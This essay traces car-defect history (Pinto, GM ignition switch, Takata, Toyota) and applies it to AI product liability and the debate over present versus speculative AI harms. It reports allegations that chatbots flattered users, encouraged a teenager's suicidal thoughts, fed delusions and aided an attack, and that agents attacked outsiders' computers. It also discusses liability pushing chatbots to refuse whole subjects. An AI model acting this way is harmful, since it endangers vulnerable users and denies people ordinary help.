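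Schwartz also corrected *Mother Jones*'s claim of at least 500 deaths. NHTSA knew of 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto fires, and Schwartz thought the true number was much closer to that. Many American cars of the time had the fuel tank in the same place, and the Pinto's overall death rate was about normal for a small car. The legend persisted after his article. Almost 20 years later, a columnist at WardsAuto, a trade publication, mentioned exploding Pintos in a piece about Toyota and had to publish a correction after a Ford manager complained.

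Schwartz still thought that the Pinto probably had a worse record than other cars for fatal rear-end fires, and that Ford had rejected known improvements partly because of cost. A separate internal document, described by the appeals court, is much better evidence against Ford than the famous memo. In it, Ford staff recommended delaying better tank protection in all its cars for two years to save $20.9 million.

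Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and similar Mercury cars in June 1978, after NHTSA made an initial finding of a defect. After three teenage girls died that August, prosecutors in Indiana charged the company with reckless homicide over their deaths. Ford got the trial moved to the small town of Winamac because of local feeling against the company, according to the law professor Richard Epstein. The jury there acquitted Ford in 1980.

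### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small GM cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position. The engine then stopped, the steering and brakes lost their power assistance, and the airbags switched off, often just before a crash.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to recall these cars. Valukas (2014), *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, found that in 2002 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible for the switch, approved it although it took less force to turn than GM's specification required. GM engineers knew of cars stalling in this way before the Cobalt went on sale in 2004. They classed the problem as "customer convenience" because a driver could still steer and brake a stalled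 car. They did not understand that GM's design also turned off the airbags when this happened.

After that mistake, every later decision looked reasonable to the people making it. In 2005 engineers proposed changing the key so that the ring would pull on it less, but committees rejected or dropped the fixes. One review concluded that no solution offered an "acceptable business case". GM instead told dealers that the fault was more likely if the driver was short and had a heavy key chain, and that customers should remove items from the key chain.

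In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so nobody could tell from the records why new cars had become safer. For years GM investigators could not explain why airbags failed in early Cobalts but not in later ones. A Wisconsin state trooper had already connected the switch to the airbags in a crash report in early 2007. A copy was in GM's files, but it did not help the investigators. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt bought a replacement switch, compared it with the one from her car and found the difference.

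GM began recalling cars with the faulty ignition switch in February 2014. It eventually recalled 2.6 million cars and dismissed 15 people. In his internal investigation report for GM, Valukas wrote that the Cobalt ignition switch "passed through an astonishing number of committees" (quoted in NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report*, 2014). He also described a "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan that nobody intends to carry out. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that outside lawyers had warned GM it could face punitive damages, and that a product safety team had tried to reproduce the fault by driving around a company parking lot.

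Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, stressed that Valukas had found no cover-up and no evidence that anyone traded safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. The claim about cost is true only in a narrow sense. Engineers did weigh the cost of a fix, but they weighed it against customers' annoyance because they had already decided that the defect wasn't a safety problem.

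When Valukas reported, GM had counted at least 13 deaths. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran its compensation fund, later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. He used a more generous standard of proof than a court would, so some of those crashes may have had other causes, but GM's earlier count was clearly far too low. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to settle a federal criminal case.

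Valukas was chairman of a law firm that had worked for GM, and the Center for Auto Safety thought he had been too lenient with the company. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objected that he had ignored 2,004 claims of death and injury in the recalled models, which GM itself had reported to NHTSA. It added that stalling had led to over 300 safety recalls, which makes it hard to excuse treating stalling as a matter of "customer convenience". The 2,004 claims cover crashes of all kinds, so they are weak evidence of how many people the switch killed, but they do show that NHTSA had a reason to investigate. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine reporting on a government audit, NHTSA staff had received data on the switch as early as 2003, and in 2007 they considered an investigation into the airbags and decided against it.

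### Takata's airbags

An airbag inflates when a chemical propellant burns and fills it with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which is cheap but can break down over years of heat and humidity. It then burns too fast, and the metal inflator bursts and throws fragments at the driver.

Takata's own tests had shown problems from early on. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to fraud, admitting that from about 2000 to 2015 it had given carmakers false or altered reports on how its inflators performed. It agreed to pay $1 billion, including $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for injured people. It went bankrupt the same year.

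The false reports were only part of the reason for the delay. When a Takata inflator burst in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, both companies treated it as an oddity. Honda's first recall, in 2008, covered only about 4,000 cars. Over the next few years Takata blamed errors at particular factories, such as damp propellant or a badly adjusted press, and each recall covered only the cars those errors could have affected. In product liability terms, Takata kept reporting manufacturing defects when the inflators had a design defect. NHTSA asked about the early recalls in 2009 and closed its inquiry the following year.

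GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a study by Congress's audit office, puts the eventual recall at 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers, with 27 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the United States. Replacement parts were so scarce that NHTSA had to decide which cars would get them first, starting with older cars in hot, humid places. Carmakers sent postcards, telephoned owners, offered loan cars and home repairs, and completed almost 80 percent of the repairs. That is a good result for such old cars, but it took years and left millions of airbags in place. NHTSA still has a Takata alert on its home page, warning owners not to drive some of the cars.

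### Toyota and the suspected software

Toyota's case is different, because people still disagree about whether the suspected defect existed. From the 2002 model year, the Camry used electronics instead of a cable to connect the accelerator pedal to the engine. Sensors in the pedal sent a signal to a computer, which controlled how far a motor opened the throttle. Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up on their own. In August 2009 a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego, killing an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family. Investigators blamed a floor mat that had trapped the pedal. Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States for trapped or sticking pedals, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed on Toyota*, but many people suspected the electronics.

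NHTSA had few software experts, so it asked NASA for help. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) describes the work. Engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of code for any path that could open the throttle, and ran models of the program on test benches. They bought six cars from owners who had complained, took parts apart and exposed the cars to strong electromagnetic interference. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none sped up.

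The engineers did find weaknesses. One pedal contained a "tin whisker", a hair of metal that had grown between two contacts and partly short-circuited them. Combined with a specific second fault, this could in theory have made the computer respond as if a driver were pressing the pedal. A software failure that the backup system missed could also open the throttle, although the engineers found no way to trigger one. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the serious incidents, but warned that not finding proof didn't make such a cause impossible. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, dropped this caveat. IEEE Spectrum noted that he said, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period." Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked with lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely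 difficult for outsiders to check how the government had reached its conclusions.

Two years later an Oklahoma jury heard a different account. In 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in a 2005 Camry when, she said, the car would not slow down. The crash badly injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had spent many months studying Toyota's code in a guarded room, testified for the plaintiffs. He said one part of the program controlled the throttle and also ran several of the safety checks. A single corrupted bit of memory, he said, could stop that part while the rest of the computer kept running, so the throttle could stay open and the checks would not catch it. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the computer's memory could detect such errors.

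Toyota answered that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown the failure happening in her car. The jury awarded $3 million in total and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The company settled before the jurors could consider punitive damages and then began settling hundreds of similar claims.

Barr showed that the software was badly built and could fail dangerously, but it's much less clear that it caused many of the accidents. NHTSA read the crash recorders of several dozen Toyotas whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration. Most showed no braking at all, which suggests that the drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. NASA also found that complaints rose with publicity, and saw no general increase when the electronic throttle was introduced. But a corrupted bit leaves no physical damage, so the evidence can't rule out software in any particular crash.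 A trained AI model would be harder to investigate, because nobody can read it line by line as Barr read Toyota's program.

### Why nobody acted sooner

The companies held most of the information about defects. Takata hid its test results, and GM lost track of its own. Honda admitted in 2014 that it had left 1,729 claims of death and injury out of its early-warning reports over 11 years. NASA had largely cleared Toyota's software, but Toyota still paid $1.2 billion in 2014 to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about its floor mats and sticking pedals. A regulator that relies on makers' reports will usually learn late about problems that makers don't want to report or haven't understood.

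Companies also tended to blame users for overloading a truck, using a heavy key ring or pressing the wrong pedal. Sometimes they were right, but blaming the user is convenient because it ends the inquiry before anyone asks whether a different design would have kept the mistake from causing harm. Leventhal's rule in the Wheels case addresses this fairly well, since it makes manufacturers responsible for foreseeable misuse.

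Rare failures are also hard to see. The 124 deaths Feinberg counted amount to one for every 21,000 recalled cars, over about ten years when more than 30,000 people died on American roads each year. NASA put reports of unintended acceleration at about one for every 1.4 billion miles. A company that ran 100 test cars for 100,000 miles a year each would wait 140 years, on average, for a single case. Testing before sale can't find a fault like that unless somebody already suspects it and tries to provoke it. After the sale, the only way to notice it is to combine reports from a very large number of cars.

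NHTSA has too few people to investigate defects well. The inspector general found that 26 of the 27 investigations it examined from 2018 and 2019 had missed their deadlines. Preliminary evaluations, which should take 120 days, had been open for an average of 617 days. NHTSA took 695 days to refuse one petition, and staff said refusal letters took time partly because managers wanted to word them tactfully. Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023) reports that NHTSA's deputy head, Sophie Shulman, replied that the agency doesn't wait for an investigation to close before it makes a company fix a defect. That is a fair point about recalls in general, but it hardly applies to a case like GM's, where the agency never opened an investigation.

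At the time, NHTSA wanted 26 more people for defects work. The whole agency has since shrunk from 790 employees in 2024 to a reported 554 in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). But more staff would not be enough. The main defects divisions grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021 without opening more investigations. NHTSA also had data on GM's switch but failed to make sense of it. Of these causes, the companies' control of information probably did the most damage, because a better-staffed agency would still have been working from Takata's false reports.

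### What the Center for Auto Safety did

Nader and Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, founded the Center in 1970. Much of its work is spotting patterns, which NHTSA struggles to do. It collects complaints from owners, gets documents from lawyers suing carmakers, and petitions the agency to investigate. In 1974, it asked NHTSA to recall the Pinto after lawyers told it about three deaths. The agency decided there wasn't enough evidence and ordered no recall for the next four years.

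The Center was also early to read the makers' reports for signs of trouble. In a letter to Valukas, the Center for Auto Safety (2014) argued that GM's early-warning reports had revealed deaths and injuries from the switch as early as 2004. Such signs are easier to see when one knows which models to look at. Still, the Center had a fraction of NHTSA's staff and had campaigned successfully for earlier recalls, including one of 6.7 million Chevrolets whose engine mounts could break.

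Advocates and journalists make mistakes too. *Mother Jones* exaggerated the Pinto's death toll many times over, and publicity about Toyota probably led some drivers to blame the car for their own errors. They need documents to get things right, and they often have to go to court for them. In 2012 Congress told NHTSA to publish the bulletins that carmakers send to their dealers, such as GM's 2005 bulletin with advice about heavy key chains. The agency was slow to comply, so the Center sued in 2016, and NHTSA agreed to put the bulletins online.

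## Does the law treat AI systems as products?

Strict liability covers only products, so people suing over chatbots have to prove that a chatbot is a product. The plaintiffs in *Soule* and *Grimshaw* did not have to prove this about cars. American courts have not settled the question for chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge let product liability claims against one chatbot company go ahead, and the company settled before trial. A San Francisco court is now handling 33 suits against OpenAI, which argues that its chatbot, ChatGPT, is a service. The European Union has passed legislation that treats software as a product under its liability rules from December 9, 2026.

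If a court decides that an AI system is not a product, a family can still sue for negligence, but it then has to prove carelessness. In California, it also can no longer use *Barker* to shift the burden of proof to the defendant.

### Why chatbots are hard to classify

The American Law Institute defines a product mainly as a tangible thing sold for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count if people buy and use them in much the same way, but services don't. A chatbot is like a service in some respects, since the company runs it on its own computers, changes it at will and gives each user a different answer. But the company also offers one standard design to hundreds of millions of people who can't inspect it, and in that respect a chatbot is much closer to the power tool in *Greenman*. A flaw in that design can reach every user, like the hole in the lawn mower, whereas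 a lawyer's bad advice harms one client.

The harm also comes from words, which product liability law has usually not covered. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people had eaten wild mushrooms after consulting a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable, because the law of defective products covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The court distinguished pilots' charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart like a compass. It suggested that faulty software might also count as a product. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph is software, but it provides the same kind of information as the encyclopedia, so the case supports arguments both for and against treating the chatbot as a product.

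If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, the First Amendment limits when a court can award damages for them. Plaintiffs therefore prefer to base their claims on the chatbot's design. This is easy for a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what the chatbot writes, but harder for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which exists only in the chatbot's words.

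Companies may also invoke Section 230 as a defense. This 1996 law shields websites from liability for what their users post. It protects a company from being treated as the publisher of information from "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. When ChatGPT writes a new paragraph, OpenAI seems at least partly responsible for it. A company could argue that the text derives from the user's prompt and other people's writing. That is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it composes advice for one person. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, have said that it doesn't cover this kind of AI.

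### What the judge decided in Garcia

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. Google, which Garcia accused of helping develop the technology, remained a defendant, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025).

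Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product claims over the app's design, including its alleged failure to check users' ages, but not over the ideas or expressions in the app. The mushroom case had made a similar distinction between the physical book and the ideas in it.

Character Technologies also argued that the chatbot's text was speech. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The headline of one article, *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025), overstates the ruling, since she left the speech question for later.

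Conway had also assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as judges do when ruling on a motion to dismiss. Nobody had yet proved that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the evidence, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and other judges are free to disagree with it. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, writes that courts have rejected Section 230 as a defence for chatbots, but *Garcia* doesn't show that, because Character Technologies had not relied on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss.

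### The San Francisco cases

Suits against OpenAI have multiplied quickly. Matthew and Maria Raine filed theirs in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Seven more followed on November 6, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on February 3, coordinated twelve cases, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

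Five of the first eight cases were about deaths, and two of the dead were under 18, according to figures from the plaintiffs' lawyers in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that he started using ChatGPT for help with homework (McGuireWoods, *Product Liability & Mass Tort Monitor*, 2025). One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy had persuaded Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, says that Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are among the surviving plaintiffs, developed psychosis after months of using the chatbot and are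 recovering.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes liability. The families' lawyers say the first eight cases all involve the same defects: a memory that stores intimate details, a humanlike manner, sycophancy, and a tendency to prolong conversations. They also list 24-hour availability, which is a weak example of a defect because telephone helplines have it too.

The reported rulings are narrower. Murphy decided that one judge should manage the cases. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a related suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The estates of mother and son are suing separately, and Seeborg doubted that the mother's state-court case would resolve every issue in the son's, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

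The same day, another San Francisco judge told OpenAI to keep a user's account suspended until a hearing in May. The man's ex-girlfriend said that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her and that he would use it to threaten her again, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. It does show that OpenAI, unlike a 1960s carmaker, can immediately cut off a single dangerous user.

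None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT is a product. That question was still open at the start of December.

### Raine as a design-defect case

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. The negligence claims could therefore survive a ruling that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

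The parents need to show a flaw in the design, because one terrible answer could be an isolated failure, like the exploding soda bottle. They blame design choices that affected every conversation, including ChatGPT's memory and its tendency to agree with users. They also say that OpenAI once instructed its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, but changed this in May 2024 and instructed them to stay in such conversations. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, but nothing ended the exchange.

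OpenAI's software already blocked requests for copyrighted material automatically, and the parents say that a safer design could have cut off conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This is a good argument that the safer design was feasible, much like the driver's use of the Ford Mustang's bracket in *Soule*. The change would presumably cost little.

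The drawbacks of blocking conversations about suicide are harder to assess. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Given that estimate, OpenAI would find it very hard to call the danger unforeseeable. But a block would also interrupt many distressed people, some of whom might have nobody else to talk to. A jury would have to judge whether ending the conversation makes such a person safer, which a laboratory cannot test the way it can test a wheel bracket.

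In September 2025 OpenAI introduced a less drastic design, parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager seems to be in serious distress. California generally bars plaintiffs from using a later improvement like this to prove negligence, but since a 1974 ruling about a truck it has allowed such evidence in strict product liability claims. Whether ChatGPT is a product could therefore affect what evidence the jurors hear as well as what the Raines must prove.

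OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in May 2024. The Raines say that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to get ahead of a Google launch, and overruled staff who wanted more time. According to MLex, the plaintiffs in the November suits claim that people inside OpenAI had warned that the model was dangerously sycophantic. Such warnings would be strong evidence of negligence and could support punitive damages, as Ford's internal documents did in *Grimshaw*, but they would not prove a design defect under *Barker*.

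Causation may be the weakest part of the Raines' case. In 1960 the California Court of Appeal held that a careless defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person could still control the impulse. The court was readier to find liability when the defendant had meant to cause serious distress, which may help to explain why the Raines accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct in their amended complaint. They have one advantage over Jean Bookout, because ChatGPT's side of the conversation survives word for word, while the suspected software fault in her case left no trace. But the transcript can't show what Adam would have done without ChatGPT.

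OpenAI blames Adam's suicide on his misuse of ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). The company says its terms forbid minors from using the chatbot without a parent's consent and forbid anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

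The last two points bear directly on causation and could persuade a jury. The misuse argument is weaker. In California, misuse clears a maker completely only if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, although a jury can reduce the damages for a user's share of the fault. A term of use that forbids something is fairly good evidence that the company expected people to do it. GM made a similar misuse argument about overloaded trucks in the Wheels case, and the court rejected it.

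OpenAI has a stronger argument about foreseeability when a user harms somebody else. A widow whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing the company, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she also disputes a free-speech defence.

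### The states copy their cases against social media

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In its complaint, the state calls ChatGPT a dangerous product that has contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and asks the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, the media-law scholar Clay Calvert (2026) expected other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a model. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on October 14.

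Those eight states share lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Public Citizen, an advocacy group Nader founded, has joined a suit over agents that attacked outsiders' computers (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

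A deception case avoids much of the trouble in the families' suits, because consumer-protection laws apply to services as well as products, and a state generally doesn't have to prove that a false safety claim led to a particular death. But penalties usually go to the state rather than the families. A state could also win without a court finding ChatGPT's design defective, since a company can lie about a reasonably safe product.

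The states had already used this approach on social media. They accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of misleading parents and designing its apps to keep children hooked, and Meta settled in August 2026. The settlement binds no other company, but courts had already begun to side against social media companies. In February, a California judge tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok from claims about algorithms that keep young people scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California's TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026). In March, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Stan puts the verdicts at $375 million.

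The comparison with social media helps the states on Section 230, because a chatbot company has a harder time attributing the harmful words to somebody else. It may help OpenAI on free speech, because a court can order TikTok to stop its endless scrolling without restricting any videos, but a court that ordered OpenAI to make ChatGPT less agreeable would be telling the company what its software may write.

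### Europe's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 that did not mention software. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would fail in Europe. Free and open-source software is exempt unless its developer supplies it commercially. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could include psychosis of the kind Hill and Works allege.

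The basic test is still the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must now also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release, and the needs of the people it is meant for. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but if the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, with protection for trade secrets. Many Europeans have not had access to such disclosure, but American plaintiffs have long been able to get it, which is how Michael Barr got to read Toyota's code.

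In five situations the court presumes part of the case, and the company has to disprove it:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a binding safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as one in the EU AI Act | The product is defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product is defective |
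| The product is defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, but a defect or a causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is likely, or both |

The last presumption is the most important one for AI, because someone harmed by a model would not have to explain how it went wrong. But "excessively difficult" and "likely" are vague, and judges in different countries will probably interpret them differently.

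Updates also change who is responsible. Under the old rules, a maker could usually escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when it first sold the product. That defence no longer works if the defect came from the maker's own update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The maker is liable if a missing update hurts somebody, though the directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates. The maker is not liable if an update was available and the owner failed to install it.

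Companies still have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, though member states can remove this defence. It could leave a large gap in liability for AI, since developers often can't predict what a model will do. But the defence depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a company that didn't test for a known problem should not be able to use it.

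The directive also leaves the mushroom problem partly unsolved, because it does not count information, such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that this mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, its maker could argue that only the information was wrong. The injured user would reply that software which produces dangerous advice is itself defective. The user's argument seems stronger, because the chatbot produced the mistake itself while the newspaper printed a columnist's, but courts would not have to accept it.

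The new rules cover products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. A substantial update can bring an older product under them. Member states have until the same date to put the directive into national law, and Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

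### American bills on the same question

In September 2025 Senators Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States and create a federal right to sue their developers, for example over an unsafe design or a missing warning. It would also stop developers from using their terms of service to avoid liability. States could keep stronger protections.

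New Jersey's Assembly is considering a bill, A5607, that covers only chatbots and would expressly make them subject to product liability claims. Consumer and privacy groups support the bill, which follows their model bill. A committee approved it on October 19, 2026, and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The bill would change the law more in New Jersey than a similar bill would in many other states, because in 2020 a federal appeals court, applying New Jersey law, ruled that software for scoring the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product. The plaintiff's son was allegedly murdered by someone released with the help of the software.

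In October 2026 a House Democrat also circulated a draft meant to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

Critics of such bills object that a general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a jury would have to decide in hindsight how the model should have answered one question out of billions. But juries already judge car designs in hindsight, and a plaintiff would still have to identify a flaw in the model's design. Critics also worry about the effect on small developers, who can't afford years of litigation and may have no control over what others build with their models. This is a serious problem for freely published models, and the EU's exemption for non-commercial software addresses only part of it.

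The objection about speech is harder to answer. A company that can lose millions over a harmful reply, and gains little from a helpful one, has a reason to make its chatbot refuse whole subjects. People with ordinary questions about medicines or depression would get less help, and unlike the Raines, they would have nobody to sue. A jury weighing risk against utility can consider this loss only if someone proves it, and the people who lose out will not be in court. Calling chatbots products would not remove the constitutional problem either, because a book is also a product and the First Amendment still protects its contents.

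## Should present harms take priority over speculative future ones?

The families suing OpenAI are asking courts to deal with deaths that have already happened. Other warnings about AI are that humans could lose control of very capable systems, and that most or all of humanity could die as a result. Critics call these predictions speculative and want governments to start with present harms, meaning the injuries and losses that AI systems already cause or are credibly blamed for.

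Their argument has four premises:

1. Present harms are real, and researchers can measure them.
2. Regulators and courts already know how to remedy them.
3. Lawmakers, funders and researchers can attend to only so many problems.
4. Talk of catastrophe draws their attention away from present harms, which suits the companies responsible.

Therefore, governments should deal with present harms first. Few critics lean on all four premises equally.

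### The critics in their own terms

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender list harms that AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. They contrast these with a 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of industry leaders, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They argue that company labs support such claims with junk science that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender and Hanna (2026) maintained this position in their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, where they criticized a panel that Senator Bernie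 Sanders had held on AI as an existential threat.

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded Hanna's institute, focuses more on motive. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), she sees the extinction story as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies.

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) start from a different complaint, that much of the AI on sale doesn't work. Michigan's fraud-detection software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 unemployment claims. Brian Russell, one of those accused, went bankrupt, and the state took two years to clear him. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to find foreign students who had sent someone else to sit their English exam, and labelled 97 percent of the tests suspicious. The Home Office began cancelling visas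 although it had nobody who could check the results. About 12,500 people appealed, and 3,600 won.

Raji and colleagues argue that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so it should not be on the market. They call fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", because a machine has to work before it can work too well. That was a fair point about welfare software in 2022, but it is much weaker now that AI agents can carry out long software projects with little help.

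### Nader's critique applied to AI

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) borrows Nader's title as well as his argument. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for software that sorts cases into two groups. It is the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with sepsis, above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

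A product can score well in tests and still be dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

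Kroll and colleagues object to AI companies that treat safety as a property of the model, to be proved with a benchmark, much as Nader objected to carmakers who blamed each crash on a reckless driver. They draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the way parts, people and incentives interact, even when every part works as designed. One of their examples is an American health-care model that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Less money had been spent on Black patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they had been worried about bias.

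The old habit of blaming the driver also has a counterpart with AI. Suppose a hospital makes a nurse responsible for checking a chatbot's advice on medicines. If the advice is wrong and the nurse misses it, the hospital can blame the nurse. Kroll and colleagues call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", a phrase they take from the researcher Madeleine Elish.

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when such questions pull attention away from systems in use. This is hard to reconcile with their own history of disasters, which stresses that people usually knew of the hazard beforehand and that organisations discounted the warnings. Engineers warned NASA about the space shuttle Challenger's seals in cold weather before the launch that killed seven people. Some of the scientists now warning about future AI also helped to build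 the technology. Kroll and colleagues could answer that the seals were real parts that engineers had examined, while the AI systems people fear most don't exist yet. That is a good reason to give the engineers' warning more weight, but not to dismiss the scientists' warning.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's different route

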